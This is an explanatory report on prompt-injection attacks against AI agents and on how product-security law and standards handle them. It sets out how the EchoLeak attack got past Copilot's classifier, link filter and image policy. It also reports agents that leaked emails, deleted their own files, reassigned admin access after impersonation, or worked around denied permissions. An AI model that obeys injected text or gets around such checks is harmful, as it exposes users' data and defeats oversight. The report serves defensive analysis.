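EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the material the employee can open, including emails, files, internal websites and chat history, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Outsiders can't ask Copilot questions, but they can send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve.

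Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, used this to steal data in a demonstration. They sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the model followed the instructions and put sensitive information from the prompt into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the researchers' server without the employee clicking on anything. Any data in the prompt was at risk, including earlier conversation, retrieved files and emails, and the names of users and the organisation.

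Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described how the team found the vulnerability by getting past Microsoft's safeguards one at a time. A classifier was supposed to block injected instructions before they reached the model. It missed the attack email because the researchers had worded it as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers switched to images, which browsers load automatically. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

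Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs released its findings. According to the paper, Microsoft's changes included removing certain links and embedded images from incoming external content.

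Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. In its advisory, Microsoft treated EchoLeak like any other vulnerability, but it is less clear whether the law would treat every successful prompt injection that way.

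Existing standards might have caught part of this. An incomplete link filter and an approved service that fetches outside addresses are conventional weaknesses that a good tester could find without knowing anything about language models. Fixing them blocks this way of getting data out, but it doesn't stop a valid email from changing what the model does, which is how the attack began.

Similar leaks support this reading. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and put the stolen data in a web address, though the user had to click a link. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and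 a way to send data out. In June 2025, the month of the EchoLeak advisory, researchers reported a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that could leak a user's emails. OpenAI fixed it in early August.

### Training, marking and filtering

Developers have three main ways to make the model itself harder to inject. They can train it to give instructions priority over retrieved text, mark retrieved text more clearly, or detect injected text with a filter before the model reads it.

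Marking is cheap. David C notes that Microsoft found it made injection harder, and that even putting outside content between simple labels can help.

Filters vary more in quality. A filter that blocks particular phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", is weak because an attacker can rephrase the request. A trained classifier covers more variations, but Ravia points out that good training data is scarce, and an injected instruction can be on any subject and in any tone or language. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses what it calls probes to check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Its coding product adds a second classifier that checks the model's own tool calls and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker would have to get past both the probes and this classifier.

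Attackers who adapt their methods to a defence have defeated most published defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero. A vendor may still be right to combine several of them. But meeting a standard that only required such a defence would be little evidence of how well a product resists attack.

### Measured attack success rates

Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest that was one of the largest public tests of indirect injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding agents had the lowest average rate of the three types of agent tested, at 2.5%.

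Participants could try as often as they liked, so these are averages over many attempts, some of them probably half-hearted. Participants eventually broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

More recent tests measure how the success rate depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks taken from such contests. VentureBeat reported figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from the February 2026 system card.

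| Model | Tasks | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Mixed | 1 | 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Mixed | 15 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed | 1 | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed | 15 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Mixed | 15 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
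| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other companies, most of which had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The mixed tasks combine coding, other tool use and computer control, in which the agent looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard.

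Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting. It resisted 200 attempts in a coding environment but usually failed to resist when it controlled a graphical interface. A vendor could truthfully advertise the coding result while selling a product that controls a graphical interface.

The Fable 5.1 result also covers more than one model. When a request triggers Anthropic's separate filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. That happened in roughly half of the coding runs. Success rates were about the same whichever model answered, so the switch probably didn't make the result look better. Testing this setup is reasonable because customers get the same one, but the result would be hard to apply to a product that uses Fable 5.1 differently.

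Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Gray Swan also sells tests that use Shade, an automated attacker that keeps refining its injected text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses Shade to test coding and personal agents, warns that scores for different companies' models aren't strictly comparable because Shade was trained against Claude models.

Even the definition of success changes the results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, scored every attack in two ways. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to a set of fixed checks. Results also differ between tests. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time in this benchmark, but in the contest GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in no more than about 3% of attempts. A standard that set a maximum success rate would therefore mean little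 unless it also specified the test.

### Have models become hard enough to inject?

A vendor could fairly argue that prompt injection is a problem that is going away. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 6.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If no other benchmark has recorded one, training may now protect language models from prompt injection roughly as well as parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection.

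Old injections copied from the internet now almost always fail against leading models, but progress has been uneven. On *INFUSE*, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5, with a rate of 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano did better than both, at 8.4%. Many products also run on cheaper or older models than the ones at the top of the table.

Part of the fall may come from how the tests work. Benchmark attacks usually come from contests against earlier models, so a new model faces attacks written for other models. Anthropic acknowledges that models which took part in a contest tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, and it reports results only for models that didn't. It also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding successful attacks, but if it did succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, other testers' clean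 results partly reflect which attacks they tried.

A low average success rate can also hide a single attack that works very well. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. An attacker may need hundreds of failed attempts to find a text that works, but can make them privately on their own copy of the product and then post the text in every public project they can find. For developers who encounter that text, the chance that the attack works is closer to one in two than one in two hundred, at least until the vendor notices.

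However, contest conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they wanted. Real attackers usually lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks in which the attacker sends a single message and can't respond to the agent. Longer attacks might succeed more often. The rates are not estimates of how often agents are successfully attacked in everyday use.

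A falling attack success rate also does not show that the model now has a boundary between instructions and data. Because of how the database works, a parameterised query blocks even injection attacks that no one has tried. If only 0.1% of attacks on a model succeed in a test, that result is evidence that the model will resist the next attack, but it does not guarantee it.

This makes the existing clauses hard to extend to agents. CENELEC's draft aims to keep data from being mistaken for instructions. If an assessor applied that aim strictly, every agent that reads outside text would fail, including those most resistant to prompt injection. If the assessor accepted reasonable precautions instead, Microsoft 365 Copilot might well have passed in January 2025. It had an injection classifier, a link filter and a browser policy, but researchers at Aim Labs got past all three.

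## Why do access-control rules not contain an agent with tools?

An injected instruction can do only as much damage as the agent's tools and permissions allow. If the coding agent can't change the login code, an instruction hidden in an issue report can't make it do so. The CRA, EN 303 645 and IEC 62443 all have clauses about limiting what a program may do. They call for checks on who is acting and what that person may do. These checks don't contain a manipulated coding agent, because it acts as the developer and uses the developer's permissions.

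### What the clauses demand

The CRA requires products to keep out unauthorised users. EN 303 645 also recommends that software follow the principle of least privilege, under which a user or program has only the permissions its job requires.

IEC 62443-4-2 is more detailed. Under requirement CR 2.1, a component must check what authenticated users try to do against their assigned responsibilities. At higher security levels, the requirement also covers software processes and devices, and explicitly includes least privilege. The highest level adds dual approval, in which two people must confirm an action that could seriously affect the industrial process. CR 2.1 is a good example of how conventional access-control clauses work, even though the coding agent isn't an industrial product.

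Suppose an issue report has made the agent add a backdoor to the login code, and a tester then checks the agent against these clauses. The product passes on authentication, authorisation and least privilege. The developer logged in to the code editor properly, and the agent presented a valid repository access token. The server confirmed that the token permits changes to the project before accepting the backdoor. The vendor had limited the token to a single project and included write access because the agent must be able to change code to fix bugs.

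CR 2.1 ties permissions to assigned responsibilities, and the agent's responsibility is to fix bugs anywhere in the project, so giving it access to the whole project is consistent with least privilege. An assessor could object that fixing a bug in how the program displays dates doesn't require access to the login code, which would be fair if the clause applied to each task separately. But often nobody knows which files a bug involves until someone has investigated it, and the developer wants the agent to do that.

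### The confused deputy problem

The agent has acted as a confused deputy, which David C warned language models can do. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

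Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own special permission, with no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and the system directory held other sensitive files too. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

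Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

The coding agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's code handled the statistics file and the user's file in separate steps, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In the agent, one model processes the developer's request and the stranger's report together, and the resulting tool call has no record of whose text led to it. Giving the agent capabilities therefore helps only if something outside the model tracks which data influenced which action. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused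 deputy attacks* gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks and related it to information flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted data.

### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Some agents have more access rights than the person using them. Suppose a company gives its AI office assistant a single account that can read every personnel file. An employee asks the assistant about a colleague's salary. The request comes from the assistant's account, which has permission, so the database returns the figure.

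According to *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026), the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommend applying the user's own permissions when the agent retrieves data, before anything reaches the model. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent acting for them shouldn't be able to either.

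This works against the curious employee, but not against the stranger's issue report, because the coding agent already has only the developer's rights. A stricter rule would allow an action only if it appears in three sets of permissions:

P = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

P(user) is what the person may do, P(agent) is what the vendor allows this agent to do for anyone, and P(task) is what the current job requires. Conventional access control can supply P(user), and also P(agent) if the agent has its own identity. A separate identity also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the developer's in the logs. P(task) is much harder to determine, because the job may be described only by a sentence such as "fix the bug in the latest issue report".

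### Why a prohibition in the prompt is not a control

Vendors often write security rules into the prompt, such as telling an agent to obey only its owner. Such a rule makes a violation less likely but doesn't prevent it. Pogorelec quotes SANS and AWS guidance that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". A permission check in ordinary code returns the same result however persuasive the prompt is.

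In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to work out whose instructions count. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a designated owner, its own virtual machine, email, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any shell command and edit their own instruction files. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

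The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine that were unrelated to that person. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when a researcher asked for the whole email.

In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent rejected the impersonation in the existing channel because the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrator access. Ordinary code could have compared the account ID with the owner's every time.

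The study shows that these failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often. The software was at an early stage, and the researchers had deliberately left the agents' tools unrestricted, so the results don't show how well-configured access controls would have performed. Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags and similar tricks, and another would not alter stored emails directly, although it had the technical means. But several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found the private-channel method. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, announced a standards initiative in February 2026 with agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities.

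### Tools that can do almost anything

Fine-grained permissions also need tools with limited functions. A command shell, which runs whatever command the agent types, can read files, delete them, install programs and send data over the network. An agent with permission to use the shell can therefore do nearly everything the developer can do on that computer.

A vendor may not contain an agent by restricting it to an approved list of commands, because a short command can have almost unlimited effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs any code the script contains. Even without a general shell, the coding agent can edit project files and run the project's tests. Tests are programs, so unless the vendor isolates the test run, these two permissions let the agent run any code it can write.

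Blocking individual actions may not help much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a permission request. If the vendor blocks the delete command, the agent may write a script that deletes the file. Practitioners in the study also found that agents did more than asked while staying within the permissions granted.

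The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) classifies such problems as excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third place in the August 2026 edition of the non-profit's top ten security risks for language model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes the risk mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. It recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions.

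The ranking mostly reflects expert opinion, because practitioners' views counted for three quarters of the result and recorded incidents for one quarter (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms. Cyber Security News puts the total at 7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. That may be true, but the incident data still can't confirm the experts' ranking of prompt injection.

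The evidence for excessive agency may be stronger. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said excessive agency is the risk where expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity backs the OWASP project and has a commercial interest in agent security.

### Narrower tools and shorter-lived credentials

The simplest remedy is to replace broad tools with narrow ones. The coding agent's vendor could remove the shell and offer a tool that only runs the tests, inside a sandbox without access to the network or the developer's other files. The vendor could also replace direct write access to the shared code with a tool that proposes changes for someone to review. Constantin reports similar advice from Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP list, including replacing general connectors with read-only tools.

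The main drawbacks of sandboxing are maintenance and lost flexibility. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox without network access also prevents the agent from downloading a missing software library, which is a common step in fixing a bug.

Credentials can be narrower too. A permanent repository token stays useful to a thief until someone revokes it. The vendor's software could instead request a new token for each task, limited to one branch of one project and expiring after an hour. If an injection makes the agent leak the token, the thief has at most an hour to use it and can damage only that branch. But a short lifetime doesn't stop the agent from misusing the token during the task, when it could add a backdoor in seconds.

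Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for tools from different suppliers, including tools added after sale. TinyFish notes that the protocol's authorisation specification, as of June 2025, provides for narrowly scoped tokens that work only with their intended recipient. A malicious bug tracker therefore can't use the token it receives to access the code repository. These tokens don't help with the stranger's issue report, because the agent sends the correct token to the correct server.

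MCP also exposes an agent to attack through tool descriptions. The model reads a description of each tool, so an attacker who controls the description can put instructions in it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured such attacks on an agent using Qwen3-max and found that 38.1% succeeded when there was no defence.

### Checking every action against the request

An attack can also misuse the same tool that the user's task requires. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and text from an attacker makes the agent use the same tool to pay the same amount to a different account. A rule that simply allows payments would allow this one too.

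Their defence, ToolFence, puts a policy check between the model and its tools:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It lists the actions the task needs, where each sensitive detail must come from, and how many times each action may happen. For the bill, this means one payment to the account named in the bill file.
2. The agent's own model proposes a tool call.
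3. Ordinary code compares the call and its details with the list, then allows or blocks it.
4. If the task seems to need an action that isn't on the list, another isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it.

In one test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% of the time without its checks on the details of each call. Under attack, the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks when the list could be extended, 35.8% when it could not, and 40.1% with no defence.

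This method is harder to apply to the coding agent. A payment is easy to check because the bill names the recipient, but "fix the bug" doesn't name any files, and the backdoor is in the content of an edit. The policy check could stop the agent from sending the repository token to an unknown address, but it would probably allow the backdoor, particularly if the real bug were also in the login code.

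### CaMeL: planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL is a stricter design that tracks untrusted data through the whole task. It divides the work between two models (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the untrusted data, and writes a short Python program with the tool calls the task needs. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data, for example to summarise a document, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call. A policy might block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to see it.

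CaMeL restores much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database. The program fixes the possible actions before any untrusted text arrives, so the text can't add new ones. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the program runs and what the quarantined model writes. The policies are meant to limit the resulting damage.

With CaMeL, the coding agent would start with a plan to read the issue report, edit the relevant file, run the tests and submit the change. The report couldn't make the agent open the developer's password file, because the plan has no such step. But a model that had read the stranger's text would have to write the edit. A policy that blocked every edit influenced by untrusted text would stop the agent from fixing the bug, while one that allowed such edits could let the backdoor through.

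The protection also doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. Each used CaMeL without additional security policies. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email as well as the Slack message.

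Having agents pass untrusted data to each other through a separate channel fixed this. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually, and 0% with the separate channel.

### What the defences cost

CaMeL makes agents less useful. In a test of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channel between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for handling each tool's output before seeing any of it. This would probably affect coding agents more than most, since they normally read the latest error message to decide what to do next.

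Li and colleagues compared several defences on the same model, Qwen3-max, including a tool filter that restricts which tools the agent can use. AgentDojo contains fairly direct prompt injections, while AgentLAB spreads each attack over several steps. The agents completed their tasks when no attack was under way.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success rate | AgentLAB: tasks completed | AgentLAB: attack success rate |
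|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 62.4% | 76.3% |
| Tool filter | 48.3% | 1.5% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 40.1% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 29.4% |

ToolFence also took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent on a subset of tasks, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. ToolFence's designers reported these figures, and attackers who adapted to it might succeed more often. More than a quarter of the AgentLAB attacks still succeeded, but a vendor who saw only the AgentDojo results could conclude that ToolFence had solved the problem with almost no drawbacks.

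For the strongest models, it is harder to tell whether CaMeL's protection is worth the loss of usefulness. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test even without CaMeL, so on those figures CaMeL only made it less useful. The researchers warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks might still work. CaMeL's advantage is that it limits which actions are possible even when the model doesn't recognise an attack.

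### The three-property rule

A simpler approach is to avoid dangerous combinations of abilities. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work only with human approval or another reliable check, not autonomously. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's similar warning, but broadened his third element, a way to send data out, to include making changes.

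The coding agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' issue reports, holds a repository token, and changes code. Meta's example of a coding agent avoids the first property by filtering data by author. The vendor could do the same and accept issue reports only from project members, but a public project would lose many of its bug reports. Without access to the repository or the ability to change code, the agent could not submit a fix.

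An assessor can check most of the rule from the product's design, without estimating how well the model resists injection. But an agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits a public website could deface the site without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and points out that a design can satisfy it and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

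### When users approve by habit

Several of these remedies leave the hardest decisions to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Users could approve that many without being careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a vendor blog that relays Anthropic's figures, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed the other 116. As a trained model, the classifier is also open to attack. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the result.

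Even attentive users often find the prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information. Some products also offer an "always allow" option, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises for silently widening what the agent may do.

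Asking users for approval less often may work better. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, asking about risky ones and prohibiting some entirely. It also suggests making actions reversible, so that users don't have to catch every mistake in advance. It hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate and leaves this for future studies to test, though Anthropic's figures are consistent with it.

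A developer who approves the agent's plan might miss the backdoor, since the plan might say only that the agent will fix the reported bug. They would have to notice the extra change when reviewing the code. A tester can easily confirm that an agent asks for approval before running a risky command, but the agent would pass that test even if its users approved 95% of the dangerous commands it showed them.

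## What escapes an assessment made once, before sale?

The attacks described so far would work on a product that hasn't changed since its assessment. The coding agent, however, may soon change. Its vendor could leave the extension untouched for a year while the model behind it changes, its stored notes grow, and developers connect it to tools that didn't exist when it was assessed. The CRA has a rule for changes after sale, but its drafters had software updates in mind.

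### What reopens an assessment

Under the CRA, the manufacturer assesses a product as it is when it goes on the market. After that, only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The legal text on EUR-Lex defines this as a change that affects the product's compliance with Part I of Annex I or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A security update that only lowers the risk doesn't normally count. After a substantial modification, the law treats the product as new, but the manufacturer can reuse earlier tests for the parts the change doesn't affect.

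The rule also determines whether many existing products ever come fully under the CRA. Most of its requirements apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK.

The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, from March 2026, uses examples to explain when an update is a substantial modification. The size of the change doesn't matter. Adding a "remember me" option that stores login tokens is a substantial modification if the manufacturer never assessed the risk of token theft. Adding group chat to a messaging app isn't one if the original risk assessment already covered group chat. The guidance advises manufacturers to ask whether an update opens new routes for threats, enables new attacks, or makes known attacks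 more likely or more harmful.

The Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu expects authorities to treat it as their reference point (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

In practice, the manufacturer compares each change with its own earlier risk assessment, and the more changes that assessment anticipated, the less often the manufacturer has to repeat it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, makes this point about the AI Act, which defines substantial modification in much the same way, and writes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to draw the first assessment. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

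### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the coding agent's vendor rents its language model from another company. The extension sends each prompt to the supplier's server and receives the model's output. The supplier then starts serving a newer model from the same address. Nothing changes on the developer's computer, and the vendor releases no update.

The substantial modification rule applies to changes "to the product", so it matters whether the model is part of the product. The CRA counts remote data processing as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. A model that the vendor trains and hosts itself probably meets both conditions. It is less clear whether a rented model does. According to an article by SCHUTZWERK, generic third-party storage is normally outside the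 product, although the manufacturer must still assess it as a dependency. The article doesn't discuss AI, but a general-purpose model that thousands of companies rent seems closer to generic storage than to the vendor's own software.

Even if the model counts as part of the product, someone has to find out whether replacing it has changed the risk. Dziemian and colleagues found that models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection, so a replacement could make the agent much safer or much easier to attack. The vendor can't tell which without testing it.

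The vendor could try to avoid a new assessment by stating in the original one that the supplier will sometimes replace the model. Schnurr describes a similar case, in which a vendor changes the model inside a system that ranks job applicants. Whether this is a substantial modification under the AI Act depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it. The maker of a messaging app can anticipate group chat by working out how it will route messages and what could go wrong. But the agent's vendor can't work out how easily an attacker will redirect a model that nobody has trained yet. It could at most commit to a condition, such as switching only if the new model does no worse on a specified set of attacks.

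Another duty is more likely to cover the replacement. According to the draft guidance, manufacturers must keep the risk assessment accurate and up to date whether or not a change is substantial. A vendor that rents its model can do this only if it learns of the replacement, so a careful vendor would ask its supplier for a fixed model version and advance notice of that version's retirement.

### When memory builds up

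Many agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The coding agent might record that a project uses a particular test command, and its software would add that note to later prompts. A stranger's issue report could lead the agent to save a false note, such as a claim that the project's maintainers have approved skipping login checks during tests. That note can influence the agent's work weeks after the developer has closed the report.

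A note saved by an agent can change what the agent does, whereas a file saved in a text editor doesn't change how the editor works. If the note is treated as user data, as the file is, saving it doesn't make the agent a new product, and the substantial modification rule doesn't apply. The CRA's integrity requirement seems more relevant because it protects data and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised. But the agent wrote the note using a function the user had switched on, so a tester looking for unauthorised access would find none.

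The CRA requires products to let users restore secure default settings and delete their data. This should let a developer clear the memory, but it helps only if they already suspect a false note.

The AI Act deals more directly with systems that change in use. Its definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues take to include the accumulation of memory. When a high-risk system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. This rule is sensible if the provider can measure how much the system has changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's essential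 requirements. Most coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so this conclusion wouldn't apply to them.

### When the agent connects to a new tool

The substantial modification rule works fairly well when a vendor adds a tool. The draft guidance gives the example of a dashboard that only displays data from machines. An update that lets it control them is a substantial modification because it changes the dashboard's purpose. A coding agent that gains a tool for deploying software to live servers looks similar. The final guidance also mentions updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces reachable from outside, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*. Either description could fit a new tool that the vendor hadn't assessed.

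Often the developer adds the tool, through a connection format such as MCP. Someone other than the manufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties only if they substantially modify a product and then make it available on the market. A developer who connects a tool for their own use doesn't do that, so no one has to reassess the agent. The vendor still has some responsibility, because the CRA requires products to be secure under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Users of an agent that supports MCP will foreseeably connect other people's tools. The original assessment should therefore cover that possibility in general, although it can't cover a particular tool published two years later.

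A tool can also change after a user has connected it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that this had happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark email service. An outside developer, not Postmark, had published it. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next, 1.0.16, contained a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to a server the developer controlled. Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, though that figure doesn't show how many organisations were running it. The developer later deleted the package from the public registry, but this did not remove copies already installed.

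During the attack, the agent chose the right tool, the email reached the right person, and the user saw the expected result. The attack didn't need prompt injection or a mistake by the model. Narrower permissions wouldn't have stopped it, because the tool was meant to send email.

The CRA's closest clause requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, but it covers only components they integrate, and users had typically chosen this tool themselves. A vendor that did integrate the package might also have found little wrong with it. The CRA's recitals suggest checking a component's history of security updates and searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, but the package contained no malicious code before version 1.0.16.

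### When agents delegate to other agents

The coding agent might pass part of its task to another company's agent, such as one that specialises in testing. Each vendor has assessed its own product, but the risk may come from using the two together.

Schnurr illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital. One AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward and uses that score to set its alarms, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The scoring system's supplier then recalibrates it on newer patient data, following a plan declared in the original assessment. The update is an improvement and probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward monitor may set the wrong limits and miss a patient who is getting worse, even though nobody has changed the monitor.

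Medical devices fall outside the CRA, but agents can fail in the same way. In work by Peters-Gill and colleagues, individually protected agents failed this way when one passed an injected instruction to another. An assessor who examined either agent alone could easily have missed this.

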